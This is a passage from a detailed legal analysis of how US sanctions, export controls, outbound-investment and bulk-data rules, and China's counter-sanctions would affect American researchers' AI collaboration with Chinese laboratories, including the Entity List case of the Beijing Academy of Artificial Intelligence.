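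The professor's best reply is that a Chinese laboratory is not a terrorist group. Congress had found that terrorist groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution to them furthers that conduct. This is plainly not true of every AI laboratory in China. The government could point to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian institutions to share technology with the army. But a national policy proves little about a particular team working on X-rays. A contract between the laboratory and the army would be much better evidence.

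The outcome would therefore depend a lot on how broad the sanctions were. If OFAC blocked a few laboratories and published evidence of their military work, the government would probably win. If the President banned services to everyone in China, an American who commented on a draft by a private economist in Chengdu would have a decent chance of winning. A judge could protect her without ending the ban for anyone else, as judges did in *Smith* and *Rona*.

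AI safety advice would be a hard case. An American researcher might explain to a blocked laboratory how to stop its models from deceiving their users, which could benefit people in both countries. But the plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* lost even though they wanted to teach peaceful methods, and a more reliable model may also be more useful to an army. The researcher could argue that a ban exempting safety work would have served the government's purpose just as well. It is unclear whether a court would agree in wartime, when judges tend to defer to the executive on what helps the enemy.

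The Constitution protects independent speech much better than it protects collaboration. In *Rona*, the government conceded that the sanctions might cover a legal brief written at the prosecutor's request and in coordination with him. Co-authoring a paper also requires coordination. A professor could publish her own analysis of a blocked laboratory's methods, or an article opposing the war, with little to fear, but she would have a weaker claim to work on the same analysis with the laboratory's staff.

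If a blocked laboratory had real military ties, a court would probably follow *Humanitarian Law Project*, because it is a Supreme Court decision. The ICC victories all came from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges. Judge Castel also rejected Virgil Griffith's free-speech defence, though Griffith's alleged plan went far beyond giving advice. The ICC cases would be most useful where the government could not connect the laboratory, or the help, to the war.

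### Whether TWEA's approval rule is a prior restraint

In a declared war, TWEA would raise a different problem, because Americans would need approval before sending any message to an enemy. A rule that requires permission to speak is called a prior restraint, and courts treat it as especially serious because it stops speech before anyone can judge whether it does harm.

In *Rona*, the government argued that the professors could have applied to OFAC for a licence. Furman replied that licensing speech without "narrow, objective, and definite standards" is unconstitutional, and that OFAC's system, if anything, made the harm worse. Just Security reports that the two advocacy groups that sued in July 2026 had asked OFAC to confirm that their plans were legal and had received no reply.

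By this standard TWEA's rule looks even worse. Section 3 has no criteria for approving a message, no deadline for a decision and no way for the sender to appeal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required prompt decisions and quick review by a judge. In *Lamont* it objected to requiring a reply card, a much smaller burden than sending every email to a censor. In peacetime a court would almost certainly strike down a rule like TWEA's.

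War considerably weakens the argument for First Amendment protection. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said that the government could prevent the publication of troopships' sailing dates. An email to Beijing could contain such information, and officials would not know until they read it. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but Congress had not declared that war, and the newspapers were informing the American public. A private message to someone in enemy territory has a weaker claim to protection.

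The security argument justifies inspecting messages better than it justifies blocking them. Once a censor has read an email about a statistical proof and found nothing of use to the Chinese army, the government has little reason to hold it back. The Supreme Court has never ruled on TWEA's ban on messages, but it would probably uphold the basic duty to submit them for review during a declared war. A researcher would have a better case if the government blocked her email without giving a reason, held it for months without a decision, or rejected every message to China.

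It would be much safer for her to sue before sending the email, as the ICC plaintiffs did, than to send it first and challenge the rule later. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court held that people may ignore an unconstitutional licensing law and speak anyway. But if a court decided that TWEA's rule was constitutional, she could go to prison for sending the email.

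## Export controls on technical knowledge

Export controls already limit what American researchers may share with Chinese colleagues. They would remain in force even if the President lifted every sanction on China, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes them without a declared emergency. The Commerce Department heavily restricts advanced chips, but it has few rules about algorithms and does not control published work.

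### When a conversation needs a licence

A professor in Michigan may need a licence to share technical knowledge with a Chinese doctoral student who joins his computer engineering laboratory. It depends on what the knowledge is, whether the government controls it, whether he reveals it to her, and which country the rules treat as hers.

The deemed-export rule covers source code and "technology", which means information for developing, producing or using an item. This can include a blueprint or a casual remark. BIS's *Export* excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule. A foreign student may therefore use a program even if she is not allowed to read its source code.

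Most technology needs no licence. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, and it calls everything else under the EAR "EAR99". EAR99 items can usually go to China without a licence, unless the recipient is on a list such as the Entity List or the sender knows they will be put to a forbidden use. For an item on the Control List, the controls cover only the information "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance, according to BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*.

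Under that guidance, teaching someone to operate a controlled machine also does not by itself require a licence. Information counts as "use" technology only if it also covers installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the machine. By the same logic, the student can run experiments on a cluster of controlled Nvidia chips, although the professor would need a licence to ship one of those chips to her old university in China.

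Most machine-learning know-how is not on the Control List. Even if a laboratory keeps a new technique for stabilizing a model's training secret, the technique is at most EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the export regulations but not listed.

BIS says technical knowledge can be released through visual inspection, conversation or the use of personal expertise on a particular problem, even if nobody hands over a document. Boston College's *Key Definitions* warns staff about demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits. But the recipient has to learn something controlled. Someone walking past a machine learns very little, but might learn a lot from a circuit diagram on a whiteboard.

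BIS determines a researcher's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats someone born in Shanghai who later became Canadian as a Canadian. The State Department's separate rules on military technology are stricter and count every country where the person has held citizenship or permanent residency. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed exports*.

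The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected persons". BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* says protected persons include refugees and people with political asylum. If the student got a green card, the professor could show her controlled source code the same day. The card would help her less in a declared war, because the President could still proclaim her an enemy under the Trading with the Enemy Act.

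Her location matters too. If the professor emails the code to Beijing, he makes an ordinary export, even if the recipient has a green card or an American passport. A laboratory in Zurich that receives controlled American technology and shows it to a Chinese visitor may need a licence for a "deemed re-export".

### Penalties

The maximum criminal penalties for wilful violations are the same as IEEPA's, at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum civil penalty is nearly the same, at $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction.

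BIS sometimes imposes the maximum penalty. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the exports, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The company's compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test to goods it assembled in South Korea.

Cadence, a chip-design software company, sold to a Chinese customer that was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. BIS said Cadence had "reason to know" this. The company pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and faced combined penalties of $140 million. A professor who ignored signs that a collaborator worked for a listed military institute could face similar penalties, though the sums would be much smaller.

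Professors occasionally go to prison for sharing knowledge. J. Reece Roth of the University of Tennessee was sentenced to four years in prison in 2009, partly because he let graduate students from China and Iran work with data from an Air Force drone project. But prosecutors charged him under the stricter rules on military technology, and he had ignored warnings from his university.

### Published work and research meant for publication

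The EAR do not cover information that is already public, such as a paper in an open journal, code on a public website or a talk at a conference that anyone may attend. Under the same exclusion, researchers may send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, reviewers and conference organizers, including foreign ones, if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it.

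Sanctions law is much stricter about drafts than export-control law, so a professor who sends an unfinished paper to a co-author in a blocked laboratory could comply with the export rules and still violate sanctions.

Under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the fundamental research exclusion covers research results if people in the field ordinarily publish such results and the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The researchers can then discuss their results with anyone, including a newly arrived Chinese student.

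Laboratories tend to lose the exclusion in a few ways:

- **Controlled inputs.** The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that someone brings into the project. If a chip company lends the laboratory an unpublished design, the design stays under the EAR even if the laboratory publishes everything it learns from it.
- **A sponsor's veto.** A sponsor may read a paper first to remove its own secrets, or delay it briefly to protect a patent. If it can stop publication for other reasons, the results come under the EAR.
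- **A secrecy clause.** The same happens if the researchers agree to keep their results confidential. The exclusion returns once the restriction expires.
- **A change of mind.** Researchers who decide to keep a result private, for instance to start a company, bring that result under the EAR themselves.
- **Physical objects.** The exclusion covers only technology and software, so it never permits anyone to send a server.

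If a group publishes its paper but deliberately keeps the code private, export controls can still apply to the code. Under the rule, researchers intend to publish software "to the extent that" they are free to do so, which suggests that the controls don't apply if the group just never gets around to releasing it.

Losing the exclusion matters mainly when the subject is on the Control List or the partner is on the Entity List, because researchers can still share EAR99 information with most people in China.

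The fundamental research exclusion is easier to narrow than IEEPA's information exemption, because Congress wrote the exemption into a statute, while the exclusion is part of Commerce's own regulations. BIS could narrow it very quickly in a crisis over Taiwan. The First Amendment would set some limit. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. But the government had just loosened its encryption rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the licence requirement was constitutional.

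### Methods, weights, evaluation code and chip designs

The table below shows roughly how these rules apply to what AI researchers share. It assumes that nobody has military or weapons uses in mind.

| What the professor shares | Chinese student in Michigan | Colleague at an unlisted Chinese university | Engineer at Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published method or openly released model | No licence | No licence | No licence |
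| Results and drafts that the group means to publish | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Model weights or evaluation code that the group keeps private | Usually no licence | Usually no licence | Licence |
| Unpublished know-how for making advanced AI chips | Usually no licence | Licence | Licence |

The last row looks odd because eCFR's *Regional stability*, in its June 2026 version, requires a licence to send technology for advanced AI chips to China but exempts deemed exports. The student could therefore study a confidential accelerator design in Ann Arbor, but the professor could not email her the same file without a licence after she moved home to Shanghai. The government presumably did not want to drive out the many Chinese engineers at American chip companies. BIS amended the rule in November 2026, so a laboratory would need to check the current wording.

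Technology for "gate-all-around" transistors, the design in the most advanced chips, is an exception. A Chinese citizen generally needs a licence to see unpublished technology for making them, even in the United States. The rules refer to a general licence for this technology and are less strict for staff who already had their jobs on September 6, 2024 than for newcomers.

Researchers who test AI models for dangerous behaviour often keep the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass. Because these tests are deliberately kept unpublished, they come under the EAR. Most would be EAR99, but a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might contain controlled information about growing pathogens, and a hacking test might include controlled attack software. Researchers could need a licence to share those tests even with a Chinese student in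 the same building.

### The short life of the model-weights rule

For a time, the EAR had a rule about AI models themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers have not released the weights. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, more than almost any university could afford.

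The rule required a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. It exempted deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at an American AI company could have worked on the weights without a licence, but a Chinese student on a summer visit would have needed one.

The rule never had any practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed it through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mostly about data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the Control List entry for model weights,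 4E091, was also removed.

Unreleased weights are therefore probably EAR99 today, whatever the size of the model. If so, an American company could legally send them to an ordinary Chinese start-up, though it would have strong commercial reasons not to. It would still need a licence to send them to Huawei.

BIS has long held that a company does not export software by hosting it on an American server for foreign users who cannot download it, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A colleague in Beijing could therefore query an unreleased American model without receiving an export, as long as she received no code or controlled technology. The November rule narrows that position for large data centres.

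BIS could restore a control on weights quite quickly. The EAR have a temporary category for emerging technologies that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. If the Pentagon and the State Department agree, BIS can put a technology in this category for a year, and can extend the control twice if it has proposed it to other countries. In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images. In a war over Taiwan it could add training methods or model weights, which would be much easier than persuading Congress to declare war.

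### Standards meetings

Engineers from rival countries also meet to write technical standards, such as a common way to measure how often a model fails. The publication rules do not clearly cover these meetings, because participants discuss proposals that may never be published. When Huawei joined the Entity List in 2019, some American companies stopped taking part in meetings that its engineers attended, which gave Huawei more influence over the standards.

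BIS responded in 2020 with a special rule for Huawei, and later extended it to other listed companies. Americans may release certain technology and software to these companies without a licence for a "standards-related activity", if the aim is a standard that will be published. The rule mainly covers EAR99 and other low-sensitivity technology, plus some encryption. At a standards meeting, an American could explain to a Huawei engineer why a proposed robustness test gives misleading results, but could not pass on confidential chip designs or later help Huawei build a product that meets the standard.

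### Help that is illegal even without controlled information

Some rules restrict what Americans do, even if they share nothing that the EAR cover. US persons need a licence to "support" nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, certain missiles, or a "military-intelligence" user in China. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may help such a weapon or user. An American who taught a method to an intelligence unit of the Chinese army without a licence could therefore break the rule, even if the method was already published online.

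In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that export controls could cover an American's help with training an AI model, if the American knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A related rule bars US persons from giving some kinds of help to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, even if the equipment involved has no American parts. When BIS introduced that rule in October 2022, many American engineers in China's chip industry stopped work.

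These rules would rarely affect university researchers in peacetime, because few of them knowingly work for Chinese military intelligence. In July 2024, BIS proposed extending the restrictions on US persons to cover support for ordinary military users. If it did so during a war, an American who advised a civilian laboratory with army contracts would face a much greater legal risk.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

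The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit laboratory that publishes most of its work and has been active in international talks on AI safety. In March 2024 it hosted a meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. The United States added BAAI to the Entity List a year later.

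BIS announced the listing on March 25, 2025, along with those of about 80 other organizations. According to the Federal Register (2025) notice, BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization" and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) adds that a group of 12 entities, 11 of them in China, had developed advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users with close ties to China's military industry.

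BAAI said that it was "shocked" and that the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It called itself a private, non-profit research institution and asked Washington to reverse the listing. BAAI also said that its research is public and that it had released about 200 models, with more than 600 million downloads, and nearly 100 datasets, according to Cheng (2025) in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*.

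It is hard to tell from the public record who is right. The US government did not publish its evidence, and it did not need much, because the legal standard is only "reasonable cause to believe" based on "specific and articulable facts". But a laboratory that releases 200 open models could still build another for the army. BAAI's description of itself as private also leaves out that the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed its creation in 2018.

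BAAI will find it difficult to get off the list. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one.

The South China Morning Post reported that American companies may not supply listed organizations with "products or services" without approval. This overstates the ban, because an Entity List entry does not prohibit services as such. Americans may therefore still do quite a lot with BAAI:

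- They can read its papers and download its models, since neither is an export.
- They can speak at its conferences about published work. Bengio and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who both work in Canada, appeared at its June 2025 conference, less than three months after the listing.
- They can write a paper with its staff, if everyone is free to publish the results and no controlled or confidential input goes to Beijing.
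- They can discuss AI safety in general terms, or work on a public standard.

US researchers need a licence to send the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) a server, a company's unpublished code or the weights of an unreleased model, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would probably refuse. They would probably also need a licence to show the code or weights to a BAAI employee visiting California.

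The Wire China argues that BAAI's listing makes it harder for countries to work together on AI risks. The law interferes with this work mainly where secrecy is useful. An American group could publish a test for deceptive models without a licence, and anyone could then download it, including BAAI and the Chinese army. But if the group kept the test private so that developers could not train their models to pass it, the group would need a licence to share it with BAAI.

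These limits do not currently apply to BAAI's subsidiaries unless BIS lists them by name, because the rule on half-owned companies is suspended. That rule counts indirect ownership and adds together the shares of several listed owners. It applied only from September 29 to November 10, 2025, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), before BIS suspended it as part of a trade deal with China. It will return automatically after January 10, 2027, unless BIS extends the suspension again. Before January 2027, a laboratory that works with a Chinese start-up should find out who owns the company.

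### Senator Hawley's bill to ban joint research

Some members of Congress think these rules allow far too much. On January 29, 2025, two days after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek caused a steep fall in American technology shares, the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban AI technology imports from China and exports to China. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organizations, and from investing in Chinese AI companies.

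The bill would have made the fundamental research exclusion useless for joint US-Chinese AI projects, because it would have banned the collaboration itself, whether or not the researchers meant to publish. It would have applied even without a war or an emergency. Its import ban might also have made downloading a Chinese model a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Hawley argued that American money and data that go into Chinese AI will eventually be used against the United States. His argument has some merit. Joint research trains people as well as producing papers, and an experienced American can teach a Chinese team a great deal without revealing anything on the Control List. It is also hard to know where a civilian project's results will end up, and a complete ban would be easier to enforce than rules that depend on what someone said in a meeting.

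Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the bill would punish ordinary scientific collaboration and the use of openly available technology. American researchers also learn from Chinese papers and models. The bill would have cut them off from some of this work, while Chinese researchers could have gone on reading everything Americans published. The ban would therefore have harmed American science more than its supporters acknowledged, and it would have stopped all joint work, including work on safety.

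It would also have faced a serious First Amendment challenge. Congress can override IEEPA's information exemption but not the Constitution, and *Lamont* protects an American's right to receive foreign publications. A court might accept a ban on working inside a Chinese military laboratory, but it would be much less likely to accept one on downloading a public model or writing a paper about medical statistics with a professor in Nanjing.

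The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. Like the Taiwan bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Hawley or someone else could introduce it again, and a war over Taiwan would probably win it many more supporters.

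## Money, data and computing shared across the border

If OFAC blocked a Chinese AI laboratory, an American professor would have decent legal arguments for sending it comments on a paper, but almost none for sending it $5,000. A payment transfers property, and IEEPA was written to control such transfers. It lets the President stop any payment through a bank if a foreign country or one of its citizens has an interest in the payment.

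IEEPA's exemptions for personal communication and information do little to protect transfers of money, and neither would protect a grant for research not yet done. IEEPA also exempts some donations, but only of articles such as food, clothing and medicine that relieve human suffering. The President can override that exemption if the donations would endanger American forces in combat.

Free-speech arguments are weak too, because a ban on payments applies whatever the recipient says. In *Regan v. Wald* (1984) the Supreme Court upheld rules that stopped most Americans from spending money on travel to Cuba, which in practice stopped them from going. Congress later protected travel payments under IEEPA, but it has not protected research funding.

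### Grants, stipends, fees, prizes, salaries and cloud credits

Suppose OFAC blocks the laboratory but none of its staff individually, and issues no licences.

**A co-funded grant** would have to stop. The American university could not pay its share to the laboratory or spend the laboratory's share. If the grant agreement lets the laboratory reclaim unspent money, the laboratory still has a property interest in that money, so the university must freeze it in an interest-bearing account. The university must report the frozen money to OFAC initially and then every September for as long as it holds it. It cannot deduct any debt the laboratory owes it from the account. Two funders who each pay only their own researchers would avoid most of these problems, although a joint agreement between them would still be a contract with a blocked party.

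**A travel stipend** has the most legal protection. IEEPA's travel exemption also covers arranging the trip, so an American university could pay for its own student to visit Beijing. Paying for the laboratory's director to visit Boston is riskier. OFAC allowed a sanctioned speaker at the Beirut conference partly because the organizers had not paid for travel or lodging. A daily allowance well above the real cost of the trip would look like a fee.

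Whether a **conference fee** is allowed depends on who pays it and who receives it. A scientist from the laboratory could pay with her own money, but if the laboratory paid, the American organizers would have to freeze the money rather than refund it. An American who paid to attend the laboratory's own conference would be giving it funds, and the travel exemption probably does not cover admission.

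**A prize** could go to the scientist personally, as long as the laboratory took no share. If she were also blocked, an American foundation could name her the winner but could not pay her. If the foundation's rules already entitled her to the prize money, the foundation would have to freeze it.

**A visiting researcher's salary** can violate sanctions if it comes from a blocked laboratory. A Chinese scientist who spends a year in Michigan is a US person during her stay, so she could not accept her usual salary from such a laboratory. An American university could pay her directly, but it could not reimburse the laboratory for lending her. Many visiting scholars live on their home salaries, so this could affect people who are unaware of OFAC's rules.

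**Cloud credits**, which are vouchers for computing time, count as a service even if they are free. An American could not avoid the block by giving them to an unlisted co-author who used them for the laboratory's project. If the laboratory had bought credits in advance, the American cloud company would have to freeze the unused balance.

Under a country-wide ban on services that blocked nobody's property, American banks would usually reject a forbidden payment rather than freeze it. They would still have to report it.

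### Investment in Chinese AI companies

Since January 2, 2025, the US outbound investment rules (Part 850 of the Treasury's regulations) have prohibited some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. The rules rest on IEEPA and the national emergency declared in August 2023, but they do not block anyone. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) explains that officials were worried not only about the money but also about the management advice, contacts and prestige that American investors bring, which help a company attract staff and further investment.

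Under Part 850, Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. They also may not invest in one that trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>24</sup> if the training data are mainly biological sequences. For models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and for some uses such as cybersecurity and controlling robots, the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

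A research grant is outside these rules because the funder gets no stake in a company. The rules cover shares, loans that convert into shares, new subsidiaries and joint ventures. Two universities that only work together therefore have little to worry about, but the rules could apply to a university that sets up a joint AI company with a Chinese partner, or to a professor who puts $20,000 into a former student's start-up in Hangzhou. The U.S. Department of the Treasury does not review individual cases, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs* (2024), so the professor must work out for herself whether the deal is legal. She is responsible for what she would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry".

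She could not avoid the rules by investing through a foreign company she controls. The final rule also bars Americans from "knowingly directing" a foreign investor's prohibited deal, according to the National Law Review.

Congress put the programme into a statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), on December 18, 2025, so the programme no longer depends on a President renewing a national emergency each year. The Treasury has until March 13, 2027, to issue new regulations, and the existing ones apply until then, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*.

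The Treasury proposed those regulations on October 22, 2026, and they are much stricter. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) says they would prohibit investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, whatever its size or purpose. But *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) says they would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many purchases of stock. The professor's $20,000 investment would therefore become legal even if the start-up trained a very large model.

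The programme has been small so far. The U.S. Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That figure does not include deals that investors abandoned because of the rules, which may be the larger effect.

### Bulk data about Americans

Researchers who share data with Chinese colleagues face a separate rule from the Justice Department (28 CFR Part 202), which took effect on April 8, 2025. It also rests on IEEPA, and it covers large collections of sensitive data about Americans. A collection counts as "bulk" if it exceeds these thresholds over 12 months:

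| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Names linked to other identifiers, such as device numbers | 100,000 people |

The rule applies even to anonymized and encrypted data, so removing names does not exempt a dataset. A set of chest X-rays from 12,000 American patients is over the limit even if nobody could identify the patients.

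The rule restricts access by "covered persons", who include people living mainly in China, employees of Chinese organizations, and companies at least half owned by Chinese companies. A Chinese student in Michigan is normally not covered while she is there, so she could work on the X-rays in the laboratory.

Whether the rule allows joint research depends largely on whether anyone pays. It prohibits "data brokerage", meaning the sale or licensing of data or a similar commercial deal. In one of the rule's examples, an American and a researcher in a country such as China exchange bulk genetic data for months while writing a paper. This is legal because no money or other benefit changes hands. In another example, the same kind of exchange is illegal because a university in such a country gives an American a grant and requires her to share the underlying data.

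The rule allows hiring a Shanghai company to label the X-rays if the American side follows federal security requirements, which are meant to keep covered persons from seeing usable data. The same condition applies to other contracts for services, jobs and investment. The rule prohibits all of these contracts when they involve genetic data.

Several exemptions help researchers. The rule does not cover work under a US government grant, although the granting agency may have its own restrictions. The National Institutes of Health, for instance, cut Chinese institutions off from its controlled-access databases in April 2025. Certain clinical trials and submissions to drug regulators are exempt, and data already available to the public do not count as sensitive. Personal communication is exempt on the same terms as under IEEPA.

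The rule also exempts information and informational materials, but defines them as "expressive" material and leaves out technical or functional data. It therefore exempts a published article but not a private folder of scans. This definition could be challenged, because IEEPA protects "any information" and the Justice Department cannot use IEEPA to regulate what IEEPA exempts. The government could answer that the statute's examples, such as films and artworks, are mostly works made for an audience, and that a medical database looks quite different from all of them.

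The rule can also cover AI models. In another of its examples, a chatbot can reveal the health data it was trained on, so selling access to it in China can count as selling the data. A team that trained a model on the X-rays would need to check what the model had memorized before a Chinese partner paid to use it. China also limits sending data abroad, so a project that pooled patient data from both countries would have to follow both countries' rules.

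### Renting advanced chips from a distance

A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy advanced American chips may be able to rent them over the internet. American export controls allowed this for years. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

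Since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing to an organization whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Linked data centres count together, so a cloud company cannot stay below the limit by dividing a customer's work among them.

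Most university projects use far fewer chips than that. A Beijing professor who rents eight H200s in Malaysia to test a model would not reach the threshold alone, but the cloud company might, because the total covers all its Chinese customers at the site. A company close to the threshold may well turn away small academic customers.

The duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, and it continues after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia later starts serving large Chinese customers, its operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site shows its customers.

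The rule appears to leave a gap for data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are never exported. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to the chips. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). It was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

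US export rules can also restrict the use of computers inside China. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell H200s there case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), applicants must name the expected remote users in China, and a cloud provider must promise not to pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users unless BIS agrees. A joint team that trained a model on such a cluster could therefore need BIS's permission before the provider gave the weights to a new partner, even if the provider and the partner were both Chinese.

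### The cloud ban on Russia

In a war, the United States could cut off computing much more completely. On June 12, 2024, OFAC prohibited Americans from supplying certain information-technology services to anyone in Russia, effective three months later. An executive order from April 2022 already let the Treasury choose categories of services to ban, so OFAC did not need a new law or order.

The rule barred Americans from providing IT consultancy or design services to people in Russia. It also barred them from providing technical support or cloud services for software used to run a business, such as supply-chain management programs, or to design and manufacture products. A Russian factory that used American design software online therefore lost access to it.

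OFAC made exceptions for Russian subsidiaries of American companies, for foreign companies closing or selling their Russian businesses, and for software that the Commerce Department allowed. A separate general licence permitted services for ordinary internet communication, such as email, chat, video calls and social networking. An engineer in Moscow who lost access to her design software could therefore still email an American about engineering.

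The ban restricted some speech, because consultancy includes expert technical advice. The cloud part is easier to defend in court because it stopped Americans from running software for someone but left both sides free to talk. It did not generally cover renting bare processors to train an AI model, which is what a Chinese laboratory would want most.

For China, OFAC would probably write a broader version of its 2024 ban on Russia, covering AI training and hosting. A joint team could still meet by video but would lose its shared computing account. Wiseman and Tang report that President Trump waived sanctions on Russia in October 2026 after a diesel deal, so the 2024 ban may have changed. Even so, it shows how quickly the Treasury can act.

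### A donor in a third country

Some meetings between American and Chinese AI researchers depend on money from third countries. Suppose a Swiss foundation pays for both sides of a dialogue on AI safety, and OFAC then blocks the Chinese laboratory taking part. American sanctions do not automatically bind the foundation, but they can still affect its payments in several ways.

Paying in dollars is the most common way for a foreign funder to come under US sanctions law. If a foundation outside the United States uses a Swiss bank to send dollars to a blocked laboratory's bank in Beijing, the money usually passes through an American bank, which would be providing a service to the laboratory. IEEPA makes it unlawful to "cause a violation" as well as to commit one, so the foundation could be liable for what the American bank did. In 2017 the Singaporean company CSE Global and its subsidiary agreed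 to pay about $12 million to settle such a case, after paying for work in Iran in US dollars from an account in Singapore.

Paying in Swiss francs avoids that problem, unless the foundation uses a foreign branch of an American bank, which is itself a US person. An American programme officer working for the foundation in Geneva could not approve the grant or arrange the transfer, and it would be wise to leave her out of the decision entirely. Including American cloud credits or controlled American equipment in the gift would also make it subject to US law.

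If the foundation used francs, a Swiss bank and no American staff, its payment to the laboratory would probably be legal under American law. OFAC could still block the foundation, because most blocking orders let OFAC list foreigners who give a blocked party "material" support. OFAC seems unlikely to do that over a few plane tickets, but a bank might refuse the transfer anyway.

The American participants could normally accept the foundation's money, since a Swiss charity is not a blocked party, but not if the money really came from the Chinese laboratory. The foundation should therefore keep its donors' funds separate. Swiss funding also would not make it legal for the Americans to give the laboratory technical help at the meeting.

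## China's penalties for complying with foreign sanctions

An American university that obeys US sanctions by cutting off a Chinese partner may break Chinese law. Since 2020 China has issued six overlapping sets of rules against foreign sanctions and similar measures, and in 2026 it began using some of the strongest. It has aimed the rules mostly at companies, but several are broad enough to cover a university, a journal or a single professor.

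### Six sets of rules

The oldest of these measures is the Commerce Ministry's Unreliable Entity List, which dates from September 2020. According to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), the ministry can list foreign entities that cut off or discriminate against Chinese companies without a commercial reason, and those that harm China's national interests. It can then restrict their trade with China, their investment in China and their travel there.

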